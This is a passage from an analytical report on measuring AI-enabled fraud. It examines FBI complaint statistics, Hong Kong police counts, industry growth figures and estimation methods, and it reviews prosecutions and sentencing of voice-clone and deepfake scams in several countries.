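| Weekly profit from 10,000 emails, with enough mules for every account | $4,900 | $12,100 | $22,900 |
| Weekly profit with mules for only 15 accounts, sending just enough emails | $7,350 | $7,260 | $5,725 |

In the third row, the gang has 10,000 addresses and plenty of mules. Switching from generic emails to AI more than doubles its profit. Tailoring emails by hand would earn even more, but at seven minutes each it would take nearly 1,200 hours a week, or about 30 full-time workers. A small gang could not afford to hire them, but AI gives it most of their skill. Brundage and colleagues predicted this change.

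In the last row, the gang can empty only 15 accounts a week, so it cannot take more than $7,500 however good its emails are. Its most profitable option is to send 15,000 generic emails for $150. With AI, it would need only 6,000 emails to find the same 15 accounts, but they would cost $240. Even if AI were free, it would add at most $150 a week to the gang's profit.

A gang in that position would earn more by recruiting another mule, who would be worth $500 for every extra account the gang emptied. This changes if spam filters start blocking most generic emails or the gang runs out of addresses, because the gang then needs more from each email that arrives. It also changes if AI helps the gang open its own accounts in false names, which would raise the limit of 15.

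## How much AI-enabled fraud is counted, and how much is missed

In 2025 IC3 labeled 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received "AI Related", or 2.2%. The victims in those complaints reported losing $893 million, or 4.3% of the year's $20.9 billion in losses. Hong Kong police, who count deepfake scams separately, recorded none in the first five months of 2026. Companies that sell fraud detection report that attempts have multiplied. All three could be accurate, because IC3 counts complaints in which victims mention AI, the police count cases in which they have found a deepfake, and the companies count attempts flagged by their software.

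### What victims told the FBI

The table uses the FBI's 2025 figures. The percentages compare complaints that mention AI with all complaints of the same type.

| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of complaints | Losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
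| Confidence and romance fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses. Distress scams, which get much of the publicity, account for just over $5 million. The FBI classes them as confidence fraud, so the $5 million is presumably part of the $19 million in the table.

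Victims mention AI most often in investment fraud and least often in phishing. This probably reflects how visible AI is to them more than how often criminals use it. Someone who receives a phishing email has little reason to mention AI, even if AI wrote it, while someone who paid into an "AI trading" platform can hardly describe the fraud without mentioning AI.

Some of the labelled complaints do not concern fraud. Besides the extortion cases, 763 are about harassment or stalking. Another 63 are about intellectual property, and they account for $10.1 million, or 38%, of the losses reported for intellectual property crime that year. A software company's complaint that a former employee stole its AI code would qualify for the label, even if nobody had used AI to deceive anyone.

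People who gave their age as 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.7% for those aged 17 or under. Older victims may encounter AI less often or be less likely to recognise it. They still bore 39% of the AI-related losses ($352 million), close to their 37% share of all losses.

Other organisations have repeated the total without the FBI's definition. AARP, which represents older Americans, described the $893 million as losses "tied to AI-related scams" and gave cloned voices in family emergencies and deepfakes in investment schemes as examples. Cloned voices in family emergencies account for less than 1% of the money.

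### Complaints missing from the breakdown

The FBI also published a list of AI-related complaints by type of crime, but it is incomplete. Its entries add up to 13,496 complaints, which leaves out 8,868, or 40% of the total. The losses listed add up to $798.6 million, about $95 million less than the total.

Under IC3's rules, there should be no gap between the AI total and the sum of its crime types, because each complaint has one crime type and IC3 can add the AI label only after someone has chosen that type. The list for all complaints has a similar but smaller gap, with 24% of complaints and 3% of losses missing. The FBI does not explain either gap.

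Its AI tables list 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $658.7 million. Its cryptocurrency tables list 8,712 such complaints, with losses of $741.6 million. The AI tables may have left out every complaint without a listed type while the cryptocurrency tables kept them, which would explain the difference of 1,089 complaints and $82.9 million.

If so, the other 7,779 missing complaints involved only about $12 million, or roughly $1,500 each. About a third of the people who mentioned AI would then have lost little or nothing, and the total of 22,364 would be a poor guide to how many people lost serious money.

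### Do frauds that mention AI cost more?

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Much of this difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which has some of the largest losses, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Comparing complaints of the same type removes the effect of this mix.

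| Type of fraud | Average loss with AI mentioned | Average loss without |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $145,097 | $116,812 |
| Business email compromise | $224,123 | $122,451 |
| Confidence and romance | $30,418 | $40,396 |
| Tech support | $33,897 | $44,795 |

Victims who mentioned AI lost about 24% more than other victims in investment fraud and 83% more in business email compromise, but less in romance and tech support fraud. There are simpler explanations for this pattern than the idea that AI helps fraudsters most where the sums are large.

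Only 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned AI, so a single very large theft could account for their higher average loss. If one company had lost $13.8 million, the other 134 would have lost $122,451 on average, the same as the companies that did not mention AI. The Arup fraud in Hong Kong was almost twice as large as that hypothetical loss.

A large loss can also make a report more likely to mention AI. A company that has lost millions will probably hire investigators, who may find evidence of a cloned voice. Someone who has lost their savings may spend weeks finding out what happened and then write IC3 a long account, which is more likely to include the word "AI" than a short one. Fake "AI trading" platforms may also attract people with more money to invest. These explanations could all hold even if AI did not make the deception more effective.

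### False mentions and missed cases

IC3's label requires only a reference to AI, so it includes complaints about scams in which AI is the bait. It might also include a complaint from a woman who asked ChatGPT about her online boyfriend and reported that it had told her he was probably a scammer. Such mentions may be common, since many people use ChatGPT to check for scams.

The FBI refers to business email compromise "involving AI" and to romance scams with "a likely AI-nexus". This wording is stronger than its definition, and the FBI describes no separate check for AI use in either category.

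Counts can also be too low because they miss AI that the victim never noticed. Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT daily to write messages that victims took for a person's own words. This is better evidence that unnoticed AI is common than the FBI's, which is that complaints mentioning AI account for a small share of investment losses. That share would be just as small if most of these frauds had involved no AI.

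Many victims have not noticed the fraud. In an operation called Level Up, the FBI looks for people who are paying into fake cryptocurrency investments and warns them. It contacted 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. The share among all victims must be lower, since the operation tries to reach people before they find out. But some people will presumably never file a complaint because they still think their money is safe.

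A small rate of missed AI use would offset a large rate of wrong labels, because far more complaints lack the AI label than carry it. Suppose half of the 22,364 labelled complaints involved no AI-enabled fraud. IC3 would then have counted 11,182 complaints too many. If about 1.1% of the 986,233 unlabelled complaints concerned frauds in which the use of AI went unnoticed, IC3 would have missed as many as it wrongly included. For losses, the equivalent share is 2.2%.

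If criminals use language models as routinely as the compound workers described, the $893 million is therefore more likely too low than too high. It is less clear whether losses from cloned voices and faked faces are undercounted or overcounted, because victims sometimes mistake a human impersonator for AI.

### Growth in losses since 2023

IC3 did not record mentions of AI before 2025, so its figures cannot show whether AI-related losses are growing. But IC3 has earlier figures for each type of fraud, and if AI were driving up losses, those losses should have risen fastest in the types of fraud that AI helps most.

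| Type of fraud | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change | Complaints mentioning AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | $70m | $363m | +417% | 2.8% |
| Tech support | $925m | $2,135m | +131% | 1.2% |
| Lottery and inheritance | $95m | $194m | +105% | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | $394m | $798m | +102% | 0.8% |
| Investment | $4,570m | $8,649m | +89% | 6.0% |
| Confidence and romance | $653m | $929m | +42% | 2.7% |
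| Business email compromise | $2,947m | $3,047m | +3% | 0.5% |

The losses show no clear pattern. Losses from fake lotteries and inheritances doubled, though few forecasters saw these as a natural use for AI. Losses from business email compromise, which several forecasters expected deepfakes to transform, rose by less than inflation. Companies may have improved their payment checks over the same period, so AI may still have helped the fraudsters.

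Phishing is the most puzzling case. Complaints fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Criminals may have sent fewer but better-targeted messages, which would fit Brundage and colleagues' argument about tailored phishing. A few very large thefts could also explain the change, as could a shift in how staff classify complaints, because a complaint from someone who enters a password on a fake bank page and loses their savings could fit more than one IC3 category.

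Total losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. Even if criminals could not have stolen any of the $893 million without AI, that amount would account for only 11% of the rise. AI's full contribution could be larger if victims often failed to notice that AI was used. The 2025 total is close to the $21.4 billion that Deloitte's headline forecast implies for that year, but so far this match is little evidence of how much AI contributed.

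### Hong Kong's separate count

Hong Kong police had recorded three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024. These cases cannot confirm or refute the tenfold rise that a study had reportedly found in the first quarter, because one dated from the first quarter of 2024 and none from the first quarter of 2023, and a multiple cannot be calculated from zero.

From November 2023, the police also counted deepfake videos of officials and celebrities. According to the Hong Kong Government, they had counted 21 by May 2024, including 19 reported by the public. All but one dated from the first three months of the count. Scammers may have stopped making the videos, or people may have stopped reporting them once they were no longer a novelty.

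Police had received no report of anyone losing money as a direct result of these videos, but they could easily miss such a link. Someone who leaves a phone number after watching an advert and loses money to a "financial adviser" a month later may not mention the advert to police.

In 2024 Hong Kong's police commissioner, Raymond Siu, expected deepfake scams to be the city's next major form of fraud, Ma reports in *Hong Kong ATMs to have pop-up warnings as scam losses mount*. The following year fraud fell for the first time since 2019. Police recorded 43,212 cases, down 2.9%, and losses fell by about 11% to HK$8.1 billion, according to *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*, published by the police's anti-fraud centre (ADCC). Deepfake fraud may still have grown, but any growth was smaller than the fall in other fraud.

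Deepfakes' share of fraud also depends on whether one counts cases or money. Hong Kong police handled 32,142 frauds in the first nine months of 2025, with losses of HK$5.64 billion, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025). The cryptocurrency theft that police attributed to a cloned voice was only one of those cases, but it accounted for about one dollar in every 39 lost.

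Hong Kong police recorded 11,565 technology crimes between January and May 2026 and counted no deepfake scams. If victims there had mentioned AI as often as people who complained to IC3, they would have mentioned it in about 256 of those crimes. Both figures could describe the same set of crimes, since police can easily decide that a victim who blames AI has no evidence for it. The police category also covers only deepfakes, so it would exclude a gang that wrote all its messages with a chatbot.

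In September 2025 Rachel Hui, a superintendent in the Hong Kong police's cybercrime bureau, said they could find traces of AI in "quite a lot of ransomware cases", including the use of chatbots, according to the public broadcaster RTHK (2025). Ransomware locks a victim's files until they pay. RTHK quoted no figure from her. The police also don't record how many of the 2,143 blackmail cases they received between January 2025 and May 2026 involved AI, according to the Hong Kong Government.

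Hong Kong's authorities also have no breakdown of the methods used in identity theft. When asked for one in June 2026, the government instead described a single operation. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*, a gang had used deepfake technology to replace the portraits on identity cards reported lost. The gang used the altered cards to pass online banks' facial checks, open 19 accounts, and apply for loans and credit cards worth about HK$220,000.

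This is stronger evidence that faked faces can defeat identity checks than the city's earlier face-swap case, in which police knew of one success. But the case could be counted as one fraud, 19 accounts or 23 arrests, and its value as either HK$220,000 or the more than HK$190 million that passed through the mule accounts. The government did not say how much of the larger sum was linked to the deepfakes.

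Hong Kong police can add a fraud category when they need one. In 2026 they began counting fraud with fake payment links separately, and they had recorded 1,026 cases by the end of May, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council. These cases are easy to classify because the victim still has the link on their phone. To classify a fraud as AI-enabled, an officer would have to find out how someone made a voice or a message, often without a recording and before identifying a suspect.

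### How companies count attempts

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites three growth figures from the security industry, all via the company StingrAI. The number of deepfakes detected worldwide quadrupled between 2023 and 2024. Deepfake fraud attempts against call centres rose by 1,300%, or 14-fold, between 2024 and 2025. Face-swap attacks rose by 300% between 2023 and 2025.

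None of these percentages comes with a starting number. An increase of 1,300% could mean a rise from 10 attempts to 140 or from 10,000 to 140,000. It could also come from changes in the company's own business.

Suppose an identity-check company flags 100 faces as deepfakes in one year and 1,000 in the next. It could announce a tenfold rise. But it may have carried out three times as many checks in the second year because it won new customers, and its improved software may have caught 60% of the fakes instead of 30%. Those two changes together would produce a sixfold rise. The real increase in fakes per check would be 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 times. (These numbers are invented.)

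Repeated attempts raise the count further. The first Hong Kong face-swap gang tried to fool facial recognition at least 20 times, and police said it succeeded once. An identity-check company could correctly count 20 attacks and the police one case, but a headline based on the company's figure would make readers think there were 20 criminals or 20 victims.

Detection software also flags real people. If a company checks a million genuine customers and its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will report 1,000 deepfakes even if no one attempts fraud. If there were also 100 real deepfakes that year and the detector caught them all, 10 of every 11 faces it flagged would still be genuine. Companies can correct for this by having staff review a sample, but when they publish a growth rate without the error rate, readers can't tell how much false flags contributed to it.

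Surveys of businesses have other weaknesses. If a security company asks 500 managers whether they have faced a deepfake attack, those who have are more likely to respond. One manager may count a suspicious voicemail as an attack, while another counts only a theft. Even if the company accurately reports the share who said yes, that share doesn't show how many attacks took place.

These figures are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing the number of faces a bank's software flags each month, as long as the bank keeps the same software and types of customer. A sudden rise may then be a reason to look more closely. It is much harder to use a percentage from one company's customers to estimate fraud in a whole country.

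### An attempt to estimate deepfake investment fraud

Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether deepfake investment scams were becoming more harmful in the United States. They borrowed their approach from epidemiology, where researchers separate the number of people who fall ill from the number exposed to an infection. In this case harm, H, is the number of people who lose money in a year. Exposure, E, is the number of times that scammers approach someone with such a scam. The change in risk between two years is

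(H₂ / H₁) ÷ (E₂ / E₁)

If the number of victims rises by half while approaches double, each approach has become 25% less harmful, although more people are losing money.

To get a minimum figure for harm, the researchers had a language model search the AI Incident Database for matching cases and estimate the number of victims in each. It found 13 incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025. Its estimates for 2025 totaled between 23 and 970,166 victims. Such a wide range suggests that a few entries describe whole categories of fraud rather than single events.

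The researchers also met this problem when they studied chatbots and self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the OECD's incident monitor, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. They also warn that such databases over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Their copy of the AI Incident Database held 1,405 incidents of every kind of harm, while IC3 received 16 times as many AI-related complaints from victims in a single year.

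For a fuller estimate, they used IC3 complaints. Complaints of investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 85% of those in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. To allow for victims who do not report, they used research for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), based on surveys between 2005 and 2017. It found that about 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. This implies about 20 victims for every complaint, so they suggested there might have been 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

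These figures depend on the assumption that every cryptocurrency investment fraud used a deepfake, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how many did. At the same reporting rate, the 4,356 IC3 complaints that mention AI would mean about 91,000 victims in 2025, less than a tenth of the larger estimate, and some of those complaints concern AI only as bait.

The 4.8% reporting rate is also doubtful, because it comes from mass-market fraud, in which many victims lose small sums that they may not bother to report. Applying it to the $7.28 billion that victims said they lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 would imply total losses of about $152 billion, or roughly $610 for every American adult who uses the internet. Mengesha and colleagues did not make this calculation. People who lose large sums may well report them more often, in which case the true total would be much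 lower.

The researchers found no usable count of how often scammers approached people. Industry figures suggested to them that exposure was rising at least as fast as harm, which would mean that people were getting better at spotting these scams. But this conclusion depends heavily on how much approaches increased. If the number of investment fraud victims rose by half, the risk per approach would have fallen by more than 60% if approaches quadrupled, but risen by 25% if approaches grew by only 20%. The researchers therefore rated the trend "unclassifiable", which their method allows when the data are too weak.

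Refusing to give an answer was sensible, and more useful than choosing one of the multipliers, because it shows that the missing number is how many approaches fraudsters make. Telephone companies, dating apps and advertising platforms could estimate that better than any police force.

### What a sound count would need

IC3 could count AI-enabled fraud more accurately if it used separate labels for complaints in which the offender apparently used AI to deceive, those in which AI was only the bait, and those that mention AI for some other reason. Staff could also record the evidence that AI was used, because a saved video should count for more than a victim's suspicion.

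The FBI could correct its 2025 figures with fairly little work. Two people could independently read a random sample of 1,000 labelled complaints and estimate the share that really concerned AI-enabled fraud to within about three percentage points. They would need a separate sample for losses, with extra attention to the largest cases, because a few of them may account for much of the money lost.

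Estimating how many cases the label misses would be far harder. Reading unlabelled complaints would not help, because those victims did not know AI was used. Investigators would have to take a random sample of frauds and examine the recordings, accounts and any seized devices. For text, they might need AI companies to check whether accounts the companies had closed for fraud matched telephone numbers or web addresses in the complaints.

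Measuring unreported fraud would require a large survey of the general public. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in 1,000 loses money to AI-enabled fraud each year. A survey of 10,000 people would find about ten victims, but because of chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from five to 18 per 10,000. Among the roughly 249 million American adults who use the internet, that would mean between about 120,000 and 460,000 victims. A survey ten times as large would narrow the range considerably, but many of the victims it found would still not know whether AI was used.

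Official lists could provide a cheaper estimate. The FTC collects its own complaints and put investment scam losses at $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, compared with the FBI's $8.6 billion. The two totals are close, but they do not reveal how many victims appear in both. If they were matched by name, statisticians could use a method that biologists developed to count animals. When one list has 10,000 victims, the other has 8,000 and 400 people are on both, the estimated total is

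10,000 × 8,000 ÷ 400 = 200,000

The method assumes that victims who report to one agency are no more likely to report to the other. Some victims probably report to every agency they can, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

Annual counts would be comparable only if the definitions stayed the same. Even then, if twice as many people mention AI in their IC3 complaints for 2026, the reason may be that they have read more about it. The FBI could test this by looking at complaints about crimes where AI is of little use, such as fraud with stolen cheques. If mentions of AI doubled there too, publicity would be a better explanation than a change in what criminals do.

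## What courts charge, prove and punish, and who is caught

By early December 2026, courts in the United States, China and Britain had convicted at least five people in frauds that a court, the police or the offender himself linked to AI. Prosecutors were pursuing more than 70 others.

| Case | AI use | Basis for the AI claim | Charge | Role | Loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez, Florida | Cloned voice of a streamer | Court records, guilty plea | Money laundering, aggravated identity theft | Impostor | $260,000 | 47 months |
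| Nazarenko, New York | Images of identity documents | His account to a journalist | Identity-document fraud conspiracy | Website's creator | Unknown; forfeited $1.2m | About a year, already served |
| Wu, Huangshi | Cloned voices of grandsons | Court's inference | Fraud | Courier | 20,000 yuan from each of three women | 25 months |
| Nimo and Ashong, England | Voice matched to a false identity | Press reports of the police case | Money laundering | Launderers | Over £150,000 | 27 months each |
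| Soall, Hazan and Sheetrit, New York | Cloned voices and faces of executives | Indictment | Wire fraud, identity theft, money laundering | Alleged impostors | $129m | Awaiting extradition |
| Kowloon Bay gang, Hong Kong | Face swaps, generated photographs | Police | Conspiracy to defraud, money laundering | Alleged leader and staff | HK$34m | 14 charged |
| Huang, Hsu and 55 others, Taipei | Voice changer | Prosecutors | Fraud | Alleged leaders and staff | NT$900m | Indicted |
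| Married couple, South Korea | Deepfake personas | South Korean authorities | Fraud | Alleged leaders | 12bn won | Returned from Cambodia |
| Kumi, United States | AI-made identities | Prosecutors | Fraud | Alleged fraudster | $8m | Extradited from Ghana |

Police in Spain, Beijing and Hong Kong have announced arrests in several more cases, but journalists have not reported a verdict in any of them.

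### The $129 million indictment

The largest of these cases became public on 5 November 2026, when prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. They allegedly targeted thousands of companies for more than a year and a half, according to the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). The victims included a bank in Rhode Island, a pet food company in Florida and hospital systems in Missouri and California.

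The fraud usually began with an email from the "chief executive" asking someone in the accounts department for help with a confidential deal. Prosecutors say a telephone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes his face. The employee then had to contact a lawyer at a major firm, who gave the payment instructions. Soall often played the lawyer himself and had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The employee had presumably never heard the real lawyer speak, so Soall could use his own voice, as the "lawyers" in the grandparent scams did.

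Companies that mentioned AI in their business email compromise complaints to IC3 reported only $30.3 million in losses in 2025, less than a quarter of what these three people allegedly took. The figures cover different periods, and some of the victims were outside the United States. But a gap this large may mean that companies often leave AI out of their complaints.

### Ordinary charges

All the convictions in the table are for offences that people also commit without AI, so none of them required proof of AI use.

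Aggravated identity theft comes closest to making a cloned voice part of the offence. Under US law, the offender must use another real person's "means of identification", which can be a name or biometric data such as a voice print. A prosecutor relying on the voice alone would have to argue that a clone counts as a voice print. In Sanchez's case, prosecutors did not need to argue this because N3ON's name was on the forged agreements.

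Sanchez was convicted of money laundering and identity theft, although *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer* (Phillips, 2026) states that he "was convicted of using AI-cloning software". He pleaded guilty, so no defence expert challenged the evidence of AI in front of a jury.

American prosecutors tend to mention AI when they can. They put it in the headline when they announced Sanchez's sentence, and the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) used the term "super intelligence" for imitating voices and faces. If prosecutors don't mention AI in a recent case, that is therefore slightly stronger evidence that it wasn't used than it would have been in 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of voice cloning. It is still weak evidence. The same New York office announced the OnlyFake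 plea in February 2026 without mentioning AI, which Nazarenko later said he had used.

### How investigators can show that AI was used

The best evidence of voice-cloning fraud is a device that holds the cloning software, the source recordings and a finished file identical to the one the victim received, because this links the software to a particular fraud. Software alone shows only that the owner could have used it, and people also clone voices for videos and jokes.

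A company that sells voice cloning may have records of who uploaded a recording and what they made the clone say. Investigators can obtain these with a court order if they know which company to ask and it still has the data. Payment records can identify the company, but a monthly subscription charge does not show how the customer used the service. Neither kind of record helps if the offender ran an open-weight model on a private computer.

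Confessions can fill the gap, but only if they come from people who know how the deception worked. Wu, for example, collected cash for callers he never met. Organisers know more, but they may have reasons to distort their accounts. Before sentencing, they may want to look less culpable. Afterwards, they may want to tell a good story, as Nazarenko may have when he talked to a journalist.

AI use is easiest to prove when the output is still available. Streaming services store the songs they play, while a fraudulent phone call to a grandparent usually leaves no audio to examine. In March 2026 a man pleaded guilty in New York to a scheme in which bots streamed thousands of AI-created songs, and agreed to forfeit more than $8 million, according to Law360's *Man Pleads Guilty In $10M AI Music Service Theft Scheme Case* (2026).

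If there is a recording, forensic experts can look for traces of synthesis. How much their finding is worth depends on the detector's error rates and on what investigators already had reason to believe. Suppose a detector catches 90% of cloned voices and wrongly flags 10% of human ones. If a recording was as likely to be cloned as not before the test, a positive result makes it 90% likely to be a clone. If only one such recording in 20 is a clone, the same result makes it just 32% likely:

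(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to measure. A telephone line removes some of the detail a detector relies on, so a program tested on clean audio may do much worse on a call. An error rate measured last year may also be wrong for a cloning program released last month. American federal judges consider a method's error rate when they decide whether to admit expert evidence, so a defence lawyer could use this uncertainty to challenge a detector's results. Experts examined the fake recording of the Maryland school principal, but because of Darien's plea they never had to defend their conclusion at trial.

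The court in Huangshi had no recording and inferred that the callers had used AI. That inference was enough because Wu's guilt did not depend on it, but it would be a poor basis for punishing him more severely.

### Does using AI lengthen the sentence?

In February 2024, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced at Oxford a Justice Department policy of seeking harsher penalties for crimes that AI made much more dangerous (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*). She compared AI to a firearm, which can also make a crime more dangerous, and promised to seek changes to the sentencing guidelines if they proved inadequate. The following month she applied the policy to white-collar crime by both companies and individuals, according to Security Boulevard's *DOJ Warns Using AI in Crimes Will Mean Harsher Sentences* (2024).

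Lawyers writing for JD Supra complained that Monaco's speech gave little guidance on how this would work, and that courts might not agree. The comparison with firearms also has a legal weakness, because Congress has passed specific penalties for using a gun in a violent crime but none for using AI in a fraud. The department has since archived the speech with a warning that the information may be outdated.

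Federal judges start from sentencing guidelines that assign levels to the facts of a crime, and each added level raises the recommended range. For fraud, the amount lost usually matters most. AI can therefore lengthen a sentence by helping the offender steal more, even if no one mentions AI.

The guidelines also add two levels for "sophisticated means", defined as "especially complex or especially intricate" conduct. For a first offender at level 20, this raises the recommended range from 33–41 months to 41–51. Hiding money behind shell companies is intricate, but a voice clone may not qualify. AI is useful to criminals largely because it makes difficult tasks simple, and cloning a voice may take five minutes on a website.

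In December 2025 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, proposed a definition that could have covered AI. Under the proposal, an offender could reach the necessary complexity by using "advanced or emerging technologies" in ways that ordinary users do not (Federal Register, 2025). As cloning became an everyday consumer product, fewer AI frauds would have qualified under that wording.

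The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, objected for a different reason in its *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). It argued that under the phrase as written, a fraudster might get a longer sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car. It thought the phrase was aimed at AI, and wanted the Commission to say so and explain why AI made a fraud worse.

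Bishop (2026) reported in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* that the Commission did not adopt the proposal in April 2026. The changes it did adopt, listed in a news release (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2026), include no provision on AI. The Commission did start work on tougher guidelines for crimes involving drones, because Congress had ordered it to. AI is also absent from its *Final Priorities for Amendment Cycle* (2026), which run to May 2027, though the Commission could take it up in a general review of the guidelines.

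An inflation adjustment may shorten some sentences for AI-enabled fraud. The Commission raised the loss needed for a 14-level increase from $550,000 to $750,000, effective 1 November 2026. Under the new threshold, someone who steals $600,000 would get two levels fewer than before, which would cancel out an increase for sophisticated means.

### Sanchez and similar offenders

Sanchez's 47-month sentence looks severe beside Noman Saleem's. Saleem posed as cryptocurrency influencers on Telegram and took more than five times as much, but he received 15 months in June 2026, according to The Block's *New York man sentenced for $1.4 million crypto fraud scheme* (2026). The table also lists three other American sentences for fraud in which prosecutors described no AI.

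| Defendant | Fraud | Loss | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanchez | Posed as a streamer, with a voice clone | $260,000 | 47 months |
| Saleem | Posed as cryptocurrency influencers | Over $1.4m | 15 months |
| Jackson | Defrauded older people | Over $480,000 from one victim | 27 months |
| Saini | Tech support fraud | Over $1.2m intended | 73 months |
| Van Yeboah | Romance fraud | Over $10m | 85 months |

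Much of the gap between Sanchez's and Saleem's sentences comes from the charges. Aggravated identity theft carries a mandatory two years on top of any other sentence, so about 23 months of Sanchez's sentence were for the rest of his conduct. Saleem pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received 15 months. A conviction for aggravated identity theft as well would have raised that to 39. When prosecutors announced Sanchez's sentence, they stressed that he had exploited AI, but not that the judge had added time for it.

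Sentences also vary widely in cases without AI. Saini's was almost five times as long as Saleem's, although the amounts were similar. The Justice Department (2026) said that one of Saini's victims had lost a large part of her retirement savings, which a judge may well take into account. Deeno Jackson pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to 27 months, the Justice Department (2026) announced in January. Derrick Van Yeboah was a senior member of a Ghanaian group and dealt with victims himself for over nine years, according to CyberScoop's *Ghanaian national sentenced to 7 years in prison for stealing $10M*.

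Sentences vary too much for one or two AI cases to reveal a pattern. If sentences for similar frauds had a standard deviation of 25 months (an invented figure), a researcher would need about 100 AI cases and 100 others to have a good chance of detecting a ten-month difference. The United States has produced two AI cases, and Nazarenko, who sold documents to other criminals, is hardly comparable with Sanchez.

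Hong Kong has no sentence for deepfake fraud to compare yet. The Department of Justice's *Prosecutions Hong Kong 2025* includes none among its notable commercial cases. It does describe the case of Ding Shize, who used two forged cashier orders to obtain HK$42.9 million and was sentenced to four years and three months in prison after pleading guilty. His sentence will be a rough benchmark if a court convicts the alleged leader of the Kowloon Bay gang, who is accused of a slightly smaller fraud.

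### New offences

Most new legislation on deepfakes concerns sexual images or content labelling. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to post intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. TechSpot reported the first conviction, of an Ohio man who had made sexual images of adults and children he knew. The act does not cover scams that use a cloned voice to ask for bail money.

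Two bills in Congress would deal with fraud directly:

- The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, introduced in November 2025, would raise fines for AI-assisted fraud to between $1 million and $2 million and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025). Wire fraud already carries up to 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank, so for that offence the main change would be to the fines.
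- The U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026) went to House committees in March. It would prohibit certain digital impersonations of "an identifiable or imaginary individual", in the summary by the law firm Steptoe (2026), which still listed it as a bill in August. The word "imaginary" matters for romance fraud, where the person on the screen often does not exist.

Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. A third, the NO FAKES Act, would make online platforms remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill might help Martin Lewis get an advert taken down, but would do little to catch whoever made it. Some states have moved faster, including Pennsylvania, whose Act 35 of 2025 made it a crime to pass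 off a digital forgery of a person as genuine with intent to defraud.

In England and Wales, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation by any method. It expressly covers representations made to machines, so it applies to a face swap that fools an automated identity check.

In mainland China, rules in force since September 2025 require people who produce and distribute AI-generated content to label it. Fraudsters will not comply, but the rules may make unlabelled fakes easier to remove. The Hong Kong Government told legislators in July 2026 that it had set up a working group to look for gaps in existing law. Separately, a subcommittee of the city's Law Reform Commission is studying crimes committed with the help of computers, possibly including deepfake offences. It has not yet consulted the public.

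A specific offence of AI fraud would improve the court record, because every conviction would require evidence that AI was used. But it might produce few convictions, since a prosecutor unsure of proving that a voice was synthetic could instead charge wire fraud, which does not require that proof.

### From offence to verdict

| Case | Offence | Verdict or sentence | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, courier | April 2025 | 2025 | Under 9 months |
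| Darien, fake recording of a principal | January 2024 | April 2025 | 15 months |
| Nazarenko, OnlyFake | 2021–2024 | June 2026 | 1½ to 5½ years |
| Nimo and Ashong, launderers | 2020–2021 | March 2026 | 4 to 6 years |

In the quick cases, the suspect was easy to arrest. Nazarenko's case took longer partly because Romania had to extradite him to the United States, which it did in September 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Fraud cases that don't involve AI have similar delays. Police arrested Saini at a New York airport in August 2024, and a judge sentenced him 22 months later.

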